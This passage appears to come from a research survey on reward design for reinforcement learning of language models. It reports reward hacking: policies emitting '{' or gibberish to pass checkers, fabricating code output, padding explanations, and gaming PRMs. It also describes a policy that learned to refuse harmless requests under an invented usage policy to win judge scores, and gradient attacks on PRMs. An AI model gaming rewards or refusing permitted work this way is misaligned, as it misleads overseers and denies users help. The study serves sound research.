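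Random errors and systematic false negatives both delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at the sums.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage to training. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the policy learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all answers earned the same reward and learning stalled.

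A second set of checkers accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report resulting accuracies of 85.6% with an exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With the "Certainly" checker, the policy opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with the "python" checker it wrote code that was never run and made up the output.

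Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. Let $S$ be the set of responses that contain it, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that an exact checker would give response $y$. Then

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

$C$ is negative when responses with the trigger are worse than average. Rewarding a common trigger with a negative $C$ makes accuracy collapse, but a rare one tends to disappear before the policy learns to use it. If $C$ is positive, accuracy usually reaches a plateau rather than collapsing.

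A checker's overall error rate does not show how it will affect training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse policies, apparently because it pushed them toward answers that were consistently too high or too low. Using an exact checker in one step out of ten mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step.

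Real checkers can fail in the same way. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which raised its precision and recall on answers that the rules had rejected. After about 450 training iterations with this checker, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o judged fewer of the policy's answers correct. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted.

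The same checker had not caused this problem before fine-tuning, although direct attacks with such symbols already fooled it 23.6% of the time. The policy may not have been strong enough to find the weakness. Nearly all the attacks failed against xVerify-3B, a discriminative checker, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training.

### Why studies of imperfect checkers disagree

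Some systematic errors do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the mistakes an existing test suite makes and preregistered the main analyses. The MBPP set of Python problems has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps with each set of tests, using the same 250 problems and five random seeds, then used the extended tests to score all the trained models on new problems.

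The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But policies trained on the extended tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained on the weaker tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the weaker tests but failed the extended ones found that 47.57% were actually wrong. The figures for two other model families were 45.37% and 62.78%.

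Training rewarded the policy for programs with real bugs, but the policy did not learn to produce more of them. The rate of false positives stayed the same from the first steps, even in a run twice as long. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem and counted those that passed only the weaker tests. This check took little compute and predicted which problems would later produce the most false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

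The designs of the three studies explain most of the disagreement:

| Study | Does the same error recur? | Can one behaviour trigger it on many problems? | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, reversed results | No | No | Small up to 20–30% noise |
| Zhang | Yes | Apparently not | Too small to measure |
| Egashira and colleagues, false positives | Yes | Yes | Plateau or collapse |

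In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program can pass one problem's weak tests, but writing it does not help with other problems. The word "python" earns a reward on every problem, so every group pushes the policy in the same direction.

This reading may not hold for models larger than Zhang's, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, because a stronger policy might find a general way to exploit weak tests. The arithmetic experiments may instead overstate how readily models learn such exploits, because the researchers planted triggers that were unusually easy to learn.

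### An experiment with an exact oracle

Trainers usually see only the checker's reward, which can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of rollouts early in training and 90% later, while the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The average reward goes up by half, but the share of correct rollouts falls from 54% to 45%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that one cannot tell, even from a complete record of training, whether the checker accepted incorrect responses (false positives). The record contains the checker's verdicts and the policy's behaviour, and both would be the same if every accepted response were correct. For the same reason, no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer false positives without also losing correct responses.

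The proof leaves out other sources of knowledge, such as a person who can read the response "{" and tell that it isn't an answer. Moya and colleagues show that auditing some of the accepted responses can provide enough information for a correction. In a small language-model experiment, their correction reduced false positives and raised accuracy.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a task in which the true score of every rollout can be computed. A set of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The model being trained has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it.

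An exact program, the *oracle*, finds every minimal set of features that fixes the decision whatever the values of the others. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a true reason that the explanation includes. Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this checker in seven ways:

- *Outcome-only* checks the decision and ignores the reasons.
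- *Sufficiency* checks how far the cited features are enough to fix the decision.
- *Recall-only* rewards true reasons and does not penalize extra ones.
- *Extraction noise* randomly changes which features count as cited.
- *Coarse taxonomy* treats related features as interchangeable.
- *Stale policy* uses a copy of the access rules with one rule missing.
- *Model judge* uses a language model to identify the cited features.

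Before training, the study measured each checker's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The study then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each checker for 150 steps while the oracle recorded the true scores. The policy's score started at 0.731.

| Checker | Selection error | True score after training | Steps without signal |
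|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 | 9 and 12 |
| Stale policy | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875 and 0.840 | 16 and 4 |
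| Model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

(Two scores come from two random seeds. The judge's selection error comes from a different set of explanations.)

Training with the sufficiency checker led the policy to pad its explanations. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the policy cited more than it needed, in one case eight when three determined the decision. On new access rules, the policy scored 0.940 under the checker, but its true score was 0.667. Training with the recall-only checker also led to padding.

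With the outcome-only checker, nearly every rollout soon reached the right decision and received the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. Dynamic sampling could have removed the groups of rollouts with identical rewards, but the checker would still have ignored the reasons behind each decision.

The stale rules often scored explanations wrongly but ranked them in nearly the right order, and training went well. The noise results do not contradict the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found, because 15% noise on each of ten features alters about 80% of explanations.

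Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results. A checker's damage, meaning how much it lowered the true score compared with exact rewards, was roughly proportional to its selection error times the share of steps with a signal. By this measure, optimistic checkers, which score explanations too high on average, did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The adjustment for missing signal matters because, in raw scores, the checker with 15% noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency checker, even though the noisy checker scored explanations too low.

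A replication using different software and eight configurations, which varied the model, numerical precision and other settings, reproduced the main patterns. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic checkers again did more damage relative to selection error, although the interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

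The sufficiency checker reduced performance by 0.218 in the original setup but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new one, and none of the causes the researchers tested explained the difference. The model with the smallest drop, 0.017, also padded its explanations. After the researchers gave it better initial training, the drop grew to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some competence before exploiting a checker does it much harm.

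Padding also carried over to 14 real access policies, where the model that padded its explanations got the highest combined score despite tying for the lowest precision. Training on the real policies was uninformative because the task was too easy and even exact rewards gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

The experiment is narrow. All of the policies had about 4 billion parameters, the only task was explaining access decisions, and several checkers had only one run each in the original setup. The good result with a model judge comes from one of these single runs, so it is weak evidence about judges that grade against broader rubrics.

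### Why random rewards improved some models

A random reward accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, so $t = f$, the expected advantage gap is zero, and the policy should not improve on average. But in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

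They thought training strengthened habits the model already had, and suggested that GRPO's clipping was the cause. Clipping limits how far training can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 1.2, training stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token that started at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. Random rewards could then make common behaviour more common, which would raise accuracy if that behaviour happened to work well.

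*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, and it attributes the gains to the model's existing accuracy. A stronger model writes fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce them less often.

The model may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. This is good evidence that contamination inflated the MATH-500 result.

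Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) also found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They used versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. With versions saved after the developers had begun training on selected, task-focused data, some runs with random rewards also improved greatly.

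To test the explanation based on existing accuracy, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same rollouts and random rewards. One version was saved just before training on the task-focused data and the other just after. When trained on rollouts from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on rollouts from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Both versions were rewarded for the same mistakes in each comparison, so the difference in gains must come from the model being trained.

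They also replaced the questions with random tokens. A later version of the model started at 20.5% on real problems and reached as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The instruction also specifies the answer format, so some of the gain could come from better formatting.

The largest gains in this work come from the best of many runs. One model went from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average over 16 runs rose only 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires knowing which answers are correct, which random rewards do not reveal. The experiments do support the claim that training with random rewards can sometimes bring out an ability a model already has. A gain on Qwen2.5-Math alone is therefore weak evidence that a new reward is informative, unless the same model gains much less from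 random rewards.

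## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

Even a perfect answer check gives only one number for a rollout of thousands of tokens, and that number doesn't show which steps helped. This is an example of the *credit-assignment problem*, which *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) defines, following the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, as the problem of distributing credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

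GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as Yao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), so it can separate good steps from bad ones only by comparing many rollouts. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, but 60% of the time once it has written the right equation. The average reward for rollouts with that equation is 0.1 higher than the overall average, so GRPO will eventually make the equation more likely. But each reward is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.49, so it takes about 24 rollouts with the equation to reduce the noise in their average reward to 0.1, the size of the effect.

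A step reward is meant to supply that 0.1 directly. It usually comes from a process reward model (PRM).

### Three ways to score a step

The oldest method uses human labels. People mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, and the PRM learns to predict their marks. Lightman and colleagues released a dataset of such labels, PRM800K, with *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with showing that step-level supervision can improve mathematical reasoning. Human labels are expensive, and according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of those in PRM800K are wrong.

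A second method needs only the final answer. Software cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it several times, and records the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd, an early PRM that researchers still use for comparison, learned from such labels. The method takes a lot of computation. For a 40-step solution with eight continuations from each step, the model has to write 320 continuations, about as much text as 160 full solutions. The method also requires restarting from any intermediate point, which is easy with text but not with a robot, as *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out.

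A step's share of successful continuations also doesn't establish that the step is correct. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes a solution that cancels a factor equal to zero and still reaches the right answer. A PRM trained on automatically generated step data accepted the invalid step.

The third method rewards *progress*, the change in the share of successful continuations from one step to the next. Suppose the policy starts from a problem that it solves half the time. Its first step defines the unknowns, its second sets up the right equation, its third makes a sign error, and its fourth correctly substitutes the wrong value. The final answer turns out to be wrong. After the four steps, the estimated chance of success is 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. (It stays above zero after the error because some continuations go back and correct it.)

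| Step | Final answer only | Human label | Continuation share | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the unknowns | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Set up the equation | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 3. Make a sign error | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4. Substitute the wrong value | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The answer check penalizes all four steps equally. Human labels locate the error, but they give the first two steps equal credit, although only the equation made success more likely. The label for step 4 depends on the labelling rule, and here the labeller marks any step built on an error as wrong. The continuation share gives the first step 0.5 even though it left the odds of success unchanged, and it gives the sign error a positive score. Progress is positive for the equation, negative for the sign error, and zero for the other two steps.

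Some researchers avoid step labels by training an outcome reward model and using its token probabilities as an "implicit" step reward. Cheng and colleagues note that these methods still depend heavily on checked final answers.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually score an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it. If each step's reward is its share of successful continuations, the wrong solution in the table has a total of 1.5. Repeating the fourth step ten more times would leave the chance of success at 0.2 but raise the total to 3.5, which is more than the 3.1 for a correct solution with shares of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0.

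Averaging the scores stops this trick but allows another. A solution with two correct steps out of four has an average label of 0.5. Adding four trivial but correct steps raises the average to 0.75 without fixing the error.

Policies find and exploit these loopholes. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent that made slide presentations received a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. The tool for reviewing slides always reported success, and the agent ended up calling it repeatedly. Training had no KL penalty to restrain the policy. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat the same critique many times, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

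Summed scores can also favour one kind of step. Cheng and colleagues show a solution from their training with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, several of them wrong. Their PRM gave the planning steps high scores and the wrong calculations negative ones. Summing the scores produced advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the planning steps and negative advantages for all the calculation steps. The policy learned to plan without solving the problem.

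### Taking the minimum, rewarding progress and gating on the answer

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share its score, and later steps get no score, so adding extra steps can't raise the return. In the example with planning steps, this rule made all nine steps less likely and penalized the first wrong calculation most.

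They tested the rule on three Qwen2.5 models. Training collapsed at the start with summed scores, but with the minimum, a PRM alone produced results comparable to those from checked answers with about 30% as many training steps. Their best model, which also used checked answers for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. The reduction in training steps doesn't account for the resources needed to build and run a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

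Using the minimum also has a weakness, because a solution with almost no content contains no bad step. In the example, a solution with only a vague opening sentence leaves the chance of success at 0.5. This is also the correct solution's minimum, so the two score the same. Cheng and colleagues saw policies shrink their answers to a single step or none, and changed the baseline to prevent it.

Progress rewards close both loopholes if the estimates are accurate. The changes add up to the last estimate minus the first, so the padded wrong solution gets −0.3 however often it repeats itself, the empty opening gets 0, and the correct solution gets +0.5. By a standard result on policy gradients, rewarding each step for its exact progress under the current policy gives the same expected update as rewarding the whole rollout for its final answer, but with less noise. Inaccurate estimates also reduce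 noise, but they may push the policy in the wrong direction.

The third correction, *gating*, uses the answer check to determine when step scores count. The simplest gate rewards good steps only if the final answer is right, so the padded wrong solution would get no reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does almost the reverse, using ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers and the PRM only when every rollout fails. Such groups are common. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 45.6% of problems in the MATH training set produced no correct rollout, and 39.9% still produced none after one pass of GRPO.

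In these groups, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later ones, normalized over the whole group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of rollout $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if a tendency of the policy shifts or scales every sum in a group equally. The proof does not cover the case where one rollout has a larger sum than others in its group because it has more steps, so padding a rollout with extra steps could still raise its advantage on problems the policy never solves.

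Across six benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 24.8% with GRPO, 27.8% with the gated method, and 21.7% with the same method without the gate. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with the gated method. The paper's abstract reports gains of about 20% and 12%, but those are averages of relative changes, and most of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark. A GRPO variant that removes two normalizations and needs no PRM reached 26.6% with the smaller model.

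### Attacks on process reward models

A PRM is a learned scorer, so a policy can find and exploit its scoring errors. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this in three ways on public PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen families. The Skywork models estimate the chance of eventual success, and the researchers used the estimate after the last step as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score instead.

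They first edited existing solutions and measured how far the score moved. On average, it changed as follows:

| Edit | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

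Both models correctly ignored rewording. The Qwen model also gave nearly the same scores when the question was missing, so it can rate a solution highly without being given the question. The Skywork model lowered its scores more for a missing question than for a false assumption in the reasoning. The results for unrelated questions are less certain because the paper's text describes Skywork as good at detecting the mismatch and Qwen as poor at it, whereas the averages put Qwen slightly ahead.

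For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used the PRM's gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on eight flawed solutions from 0.237 to 0.954. Adding the same string to eight solutions of problems from another year's competition raised the average from 0.305 to 0.924. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 on the second set, and the Qwen model's score fell.

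In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary GRPO training on AIME problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

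That sentence contains no error, so a minimum rewards it even though it solves nothing. The Skywork result matters for progress rewards because, on any one problem, ranking solutions by total progress is the same as ranking them by the final estimate. The arithmetic that stops padding from earning extra reward therefore gives no protection when the policy can inflate the estimate itself. The Qwen model also resisted the gradient attack but then failed completely in training, so passing the second test is weak evidence that a model will pass the third.

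To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. The other 57% survived rewording, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved.

The policy in this experiment was far too weak for AIME problems, so its accuracy had little room to improve. Agrawal and colleagues ran a fairer test on easier problems, replacing the answer check with the product of a PRM's step scores. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 31.2% with this reward, compared with 71.1% under GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 92.0% with the PRM reward and 92.3% under GRPO. It is unclear why the larger policy's accuracy barely fell. It may have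 had less to gain from the PRM's mistakes, or the run may have ended before it learned to exploit them.

Scoring solutions with a second PRM can reveal this kind of exploitation. After training on the product of Qwen scores, solutions averaged 0.51 under the Qwen model but only 0.03 under Math-Shepherd. After training with the gated method, they averaged 0.20 under Qwen and 0.14 under Math-Shepherd. Almost none of the answers were correct with either method, so the comparison shows only how well the apparent quality of the steps under one PRM holds up under another.

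### Training against an adversary

Juneja and colleagues try to make a PRM more robust by training it on errors written to fool it. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compete. One copy, the *generator*, rewrites a correct step from a worked solution so that it is wrong. The other, the PRM, has to classify each step in a mixture of correct and rewritten ones as correct or wrong.

The PRM receives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator receives +1 if the PRM accepts its wrong step, 0 if the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step was still correct. The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's examples are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of error. In one die-rolling problem, the generator began by miscounting the odd faces and later learned to take a plain average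 where the problem required a weighted one.

A program checks whether a rewritten step is really wrong by comparing its words, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. This comparison could mistake an unusual but valid step for an error, and the PRM would then learn from the wrong label.

The researchers used the finished PRM to guide four larger models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier PRM, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data, but the individual scores in their results table give smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points, respectively.

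The adversarially trained PRM had a larger advantage when it was used as a reward for training a 12-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 49.8% on the five benchmarks after training on final answers, 52.5% with the earlier PRM, and 56.9% with the adversarially trained one.

These figures measure accuracy, not resistance to a policy that searches for loopholes over a long run. The generator also explores only the errors it can produce. The PRM still accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, such as using a test for alternating series on a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced such errors.

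### When step rewards beat outcome rewards

The comparison closest to equal compute is in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, by Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026). They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, with 580 GRPO steps and five rollouts per problem in every run. The step reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

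Training on the step reward alone gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for training on the final answer alone. Mixtures that put 90%, 50% and 10% of the weight on steps reached 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%, respectively.

The step reward used more information than the outcome reward because it drew on complete worked solutions, not just their answers. It also needed no PRM, so it took little compute and left the policy no learned reward model to exploit. The policy still padded its solutions. On a sample of 45 questions, they differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for outcome training. Only 22% of them were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome training, although the paper's abstract claims the opposite. The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps had the highest share of well-formed solutions, at 60%.

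The available comparisons disagree, mostly according to where the step scores came from:

| Study | Policy size | Reward tested | Answer check only | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B | Match with worked solutions | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Juneja and colleagues | 12B | Adversarially trained PRM | 49.8% | 56.9% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B | PRM alone, scores multiplied | 24.8% | 10.0% |
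| Agrawal and colleagues | 7B | PRM alone, scores multiplied | 42.0% | 40.9% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B | PRM only when all rollouts fail | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 7B | PRM only when all rollouts fail | 42.0% | 43.6% |

Each row uses its own benchmarks, so only the last two columns of the same row are comparable. The figures also leave out much of the compute involved. Using a PRM requires training it and running it on the rollouts, and a project without one could use that compute for more rollouts.

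These drawbacks are a reason to avoid step rewards. DeepSeek did not use step rewards for R1's reasoning, and Olmo 3's developers did not use them for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek tried PRMs and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers thought that checking answers already gave enough signal and that PRMs would add step-level reward hacking.

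Both reasons are stronger at large scale. With millions of rollouts, the noise that step scores would remove averages out, and a run of 10,000 updates gives the policy many chances to exploit a PRM's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that a PRM trained before the run also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Large developers' decisions to train without step rewards are still weak evidence that such rewards can't work, because a laboratory that gets good results without them has little reason to run a matched comparison.

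Step rewards can help most on problems that the policy almost never solves, where checking the final answer gives almost no training signal. Scoring a step by the share of continuations that reach the correct answer doesn't help there, because that share is zero after every step. The scores have to come from worked solutions or from a PRM trained on other problems, and PRMs are least reliable on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that a strong PRM separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but gave low scores to many correct solutions on a harder set.

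Outcome rewards can also make a model worse at some kinds of problem. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers lowered a model's performance on abductive problems, which ask for the explanation behind an observation. Shifting 20% of the reward's weight to matching reference steps restored its performance.

If step scores help mainly early in training and encourage the model to exploit them later, a trainer can phase them out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tried this with an agent that edits video. With a constant weight on step scores, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, and the agent kept gathering evidence without committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. On three of four types of task, the agent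 then scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 it scored with outcome rewards alone. On the fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone.

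## Rewards from preference models, model judges and rubrics

Good answers to a medical question must be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, but they may share almost no sentences. A program therefore cannot check them against a reference string. The same problem applies to research writing and to proofs in prose, where a faulty argument can still end with the right statement. On these tasks, the reward has to come from a trained model that reads the response.

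Developers of reasoning models have therefore kept the basic loop of RLHF for such tasks but changed who writes the labels and how the scorer works. Language models now make many of the judgements that people used to make, which Pan and colleagues discuss as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Many scorers also write an assessment before giving a score. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in written proofs and used it to improve the model that writes them. Such a verifier can invent faults, so DeepSeek added a second check on its findings, which removed many of the invented ones.

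### Scalar preference models

The reward model in traditional RLHF gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, $r(x, y)$, and learns from pairs in which a person or a model has marked the better response. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}, \qquad L = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

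Here $y_w$ is the marked response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $L$ is the loss that training reduces. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the marked response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the loss nor the GRPO advantages, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

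Preference labels record which response won, but not why. If longer responses usually win, a reward model can lower its loss by learning to give longer responses higher scores.

Scoring takes little compute because the preference model reads the response once and writes nothing. Most of the effort goes into the training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators used search engines and ran code to verify a small set of preference pairs. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar pairs that people had labelled, and an automatic filter extended the process to a much larger pool. The researchers trained eight models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 26 million pairs.

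One of the 8-billion-parameter models averaged 79.3% on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9%, about the same as GPT-4o acting as a judge. Changes to the loss had been less effective. Among reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, every variant with a modified loss scored below the original. These benchmarks, like others that measure accuracy, are a poor guide to results in training.

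### Judges that reason before they score

A reasoning judge writes an analysis before giving a verdict. The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reads a prompt and two responses, then classifies the task. For a mathematics or coding problem, it writes its own solution and compares the responses with it. For ordinary chat, it writes a weighted rubric, explains why it chose those criteria, and applies them.

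The judge first learned to imitate about 8,700 worked judgements from stronger models. It was then trained with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for choosing the preferred response and −1 for choosing the other. The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model tested. On the mathematics portion of RM-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, its accuracy was 91.8%, compared with a previous best of 73%.

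The overall lead lasted two months. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then published results in which one 8-billion-parameter scalar model averages 85.8% on the same three benchmarks. Their best model of that size beat all existing open reward models on all seven of their benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which requires the most reasoning of the three. A judge therefore doesn't need to write out its reasoning to achieve high accuracy on these tests.

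Reasoning before every score also takes a lot of computation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per score. The researchers used 32 graphics processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. Comparing responses in pairs takes even more computation, because a group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs. Training this way took about six times as long.

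Developers have tried to reduce the computation needed for judging in two ways. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scoring and slow reasoning in one model that can switch between them. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes the training of a large model called CompassMax-V3-Thinking, compares each rollout with a reference answer where one exists, so a group of eight rollouts needs only eight comparisons. A rollout earns 1 if the judge rates it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise.

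Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether reasoning judges train better policies. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the true judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies with each judge. Every policy trained with a judge that gave only a score eventually earned a high reward from that judge while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b stopped it.

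Policies trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, with a sharp rise after about 700 to 1,000 steps. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented usage policy, and add text that praised the refusal. All 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this pattern. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the same policy scored 89.6% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, just above DeepSeek-R1. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this strategy, but the model still gave the responses high scores.

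The reasoning judges had this effect only if they had first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone produced the usual decline, probably because imitation gave the other small judges the larger model's blind spots along with its standards. If so, training a policy against a small judge that closely agrees with a stronger one makes the policy better at earning high scores from the stronger judge, but may not improve its responses.

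### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with several narrow ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is

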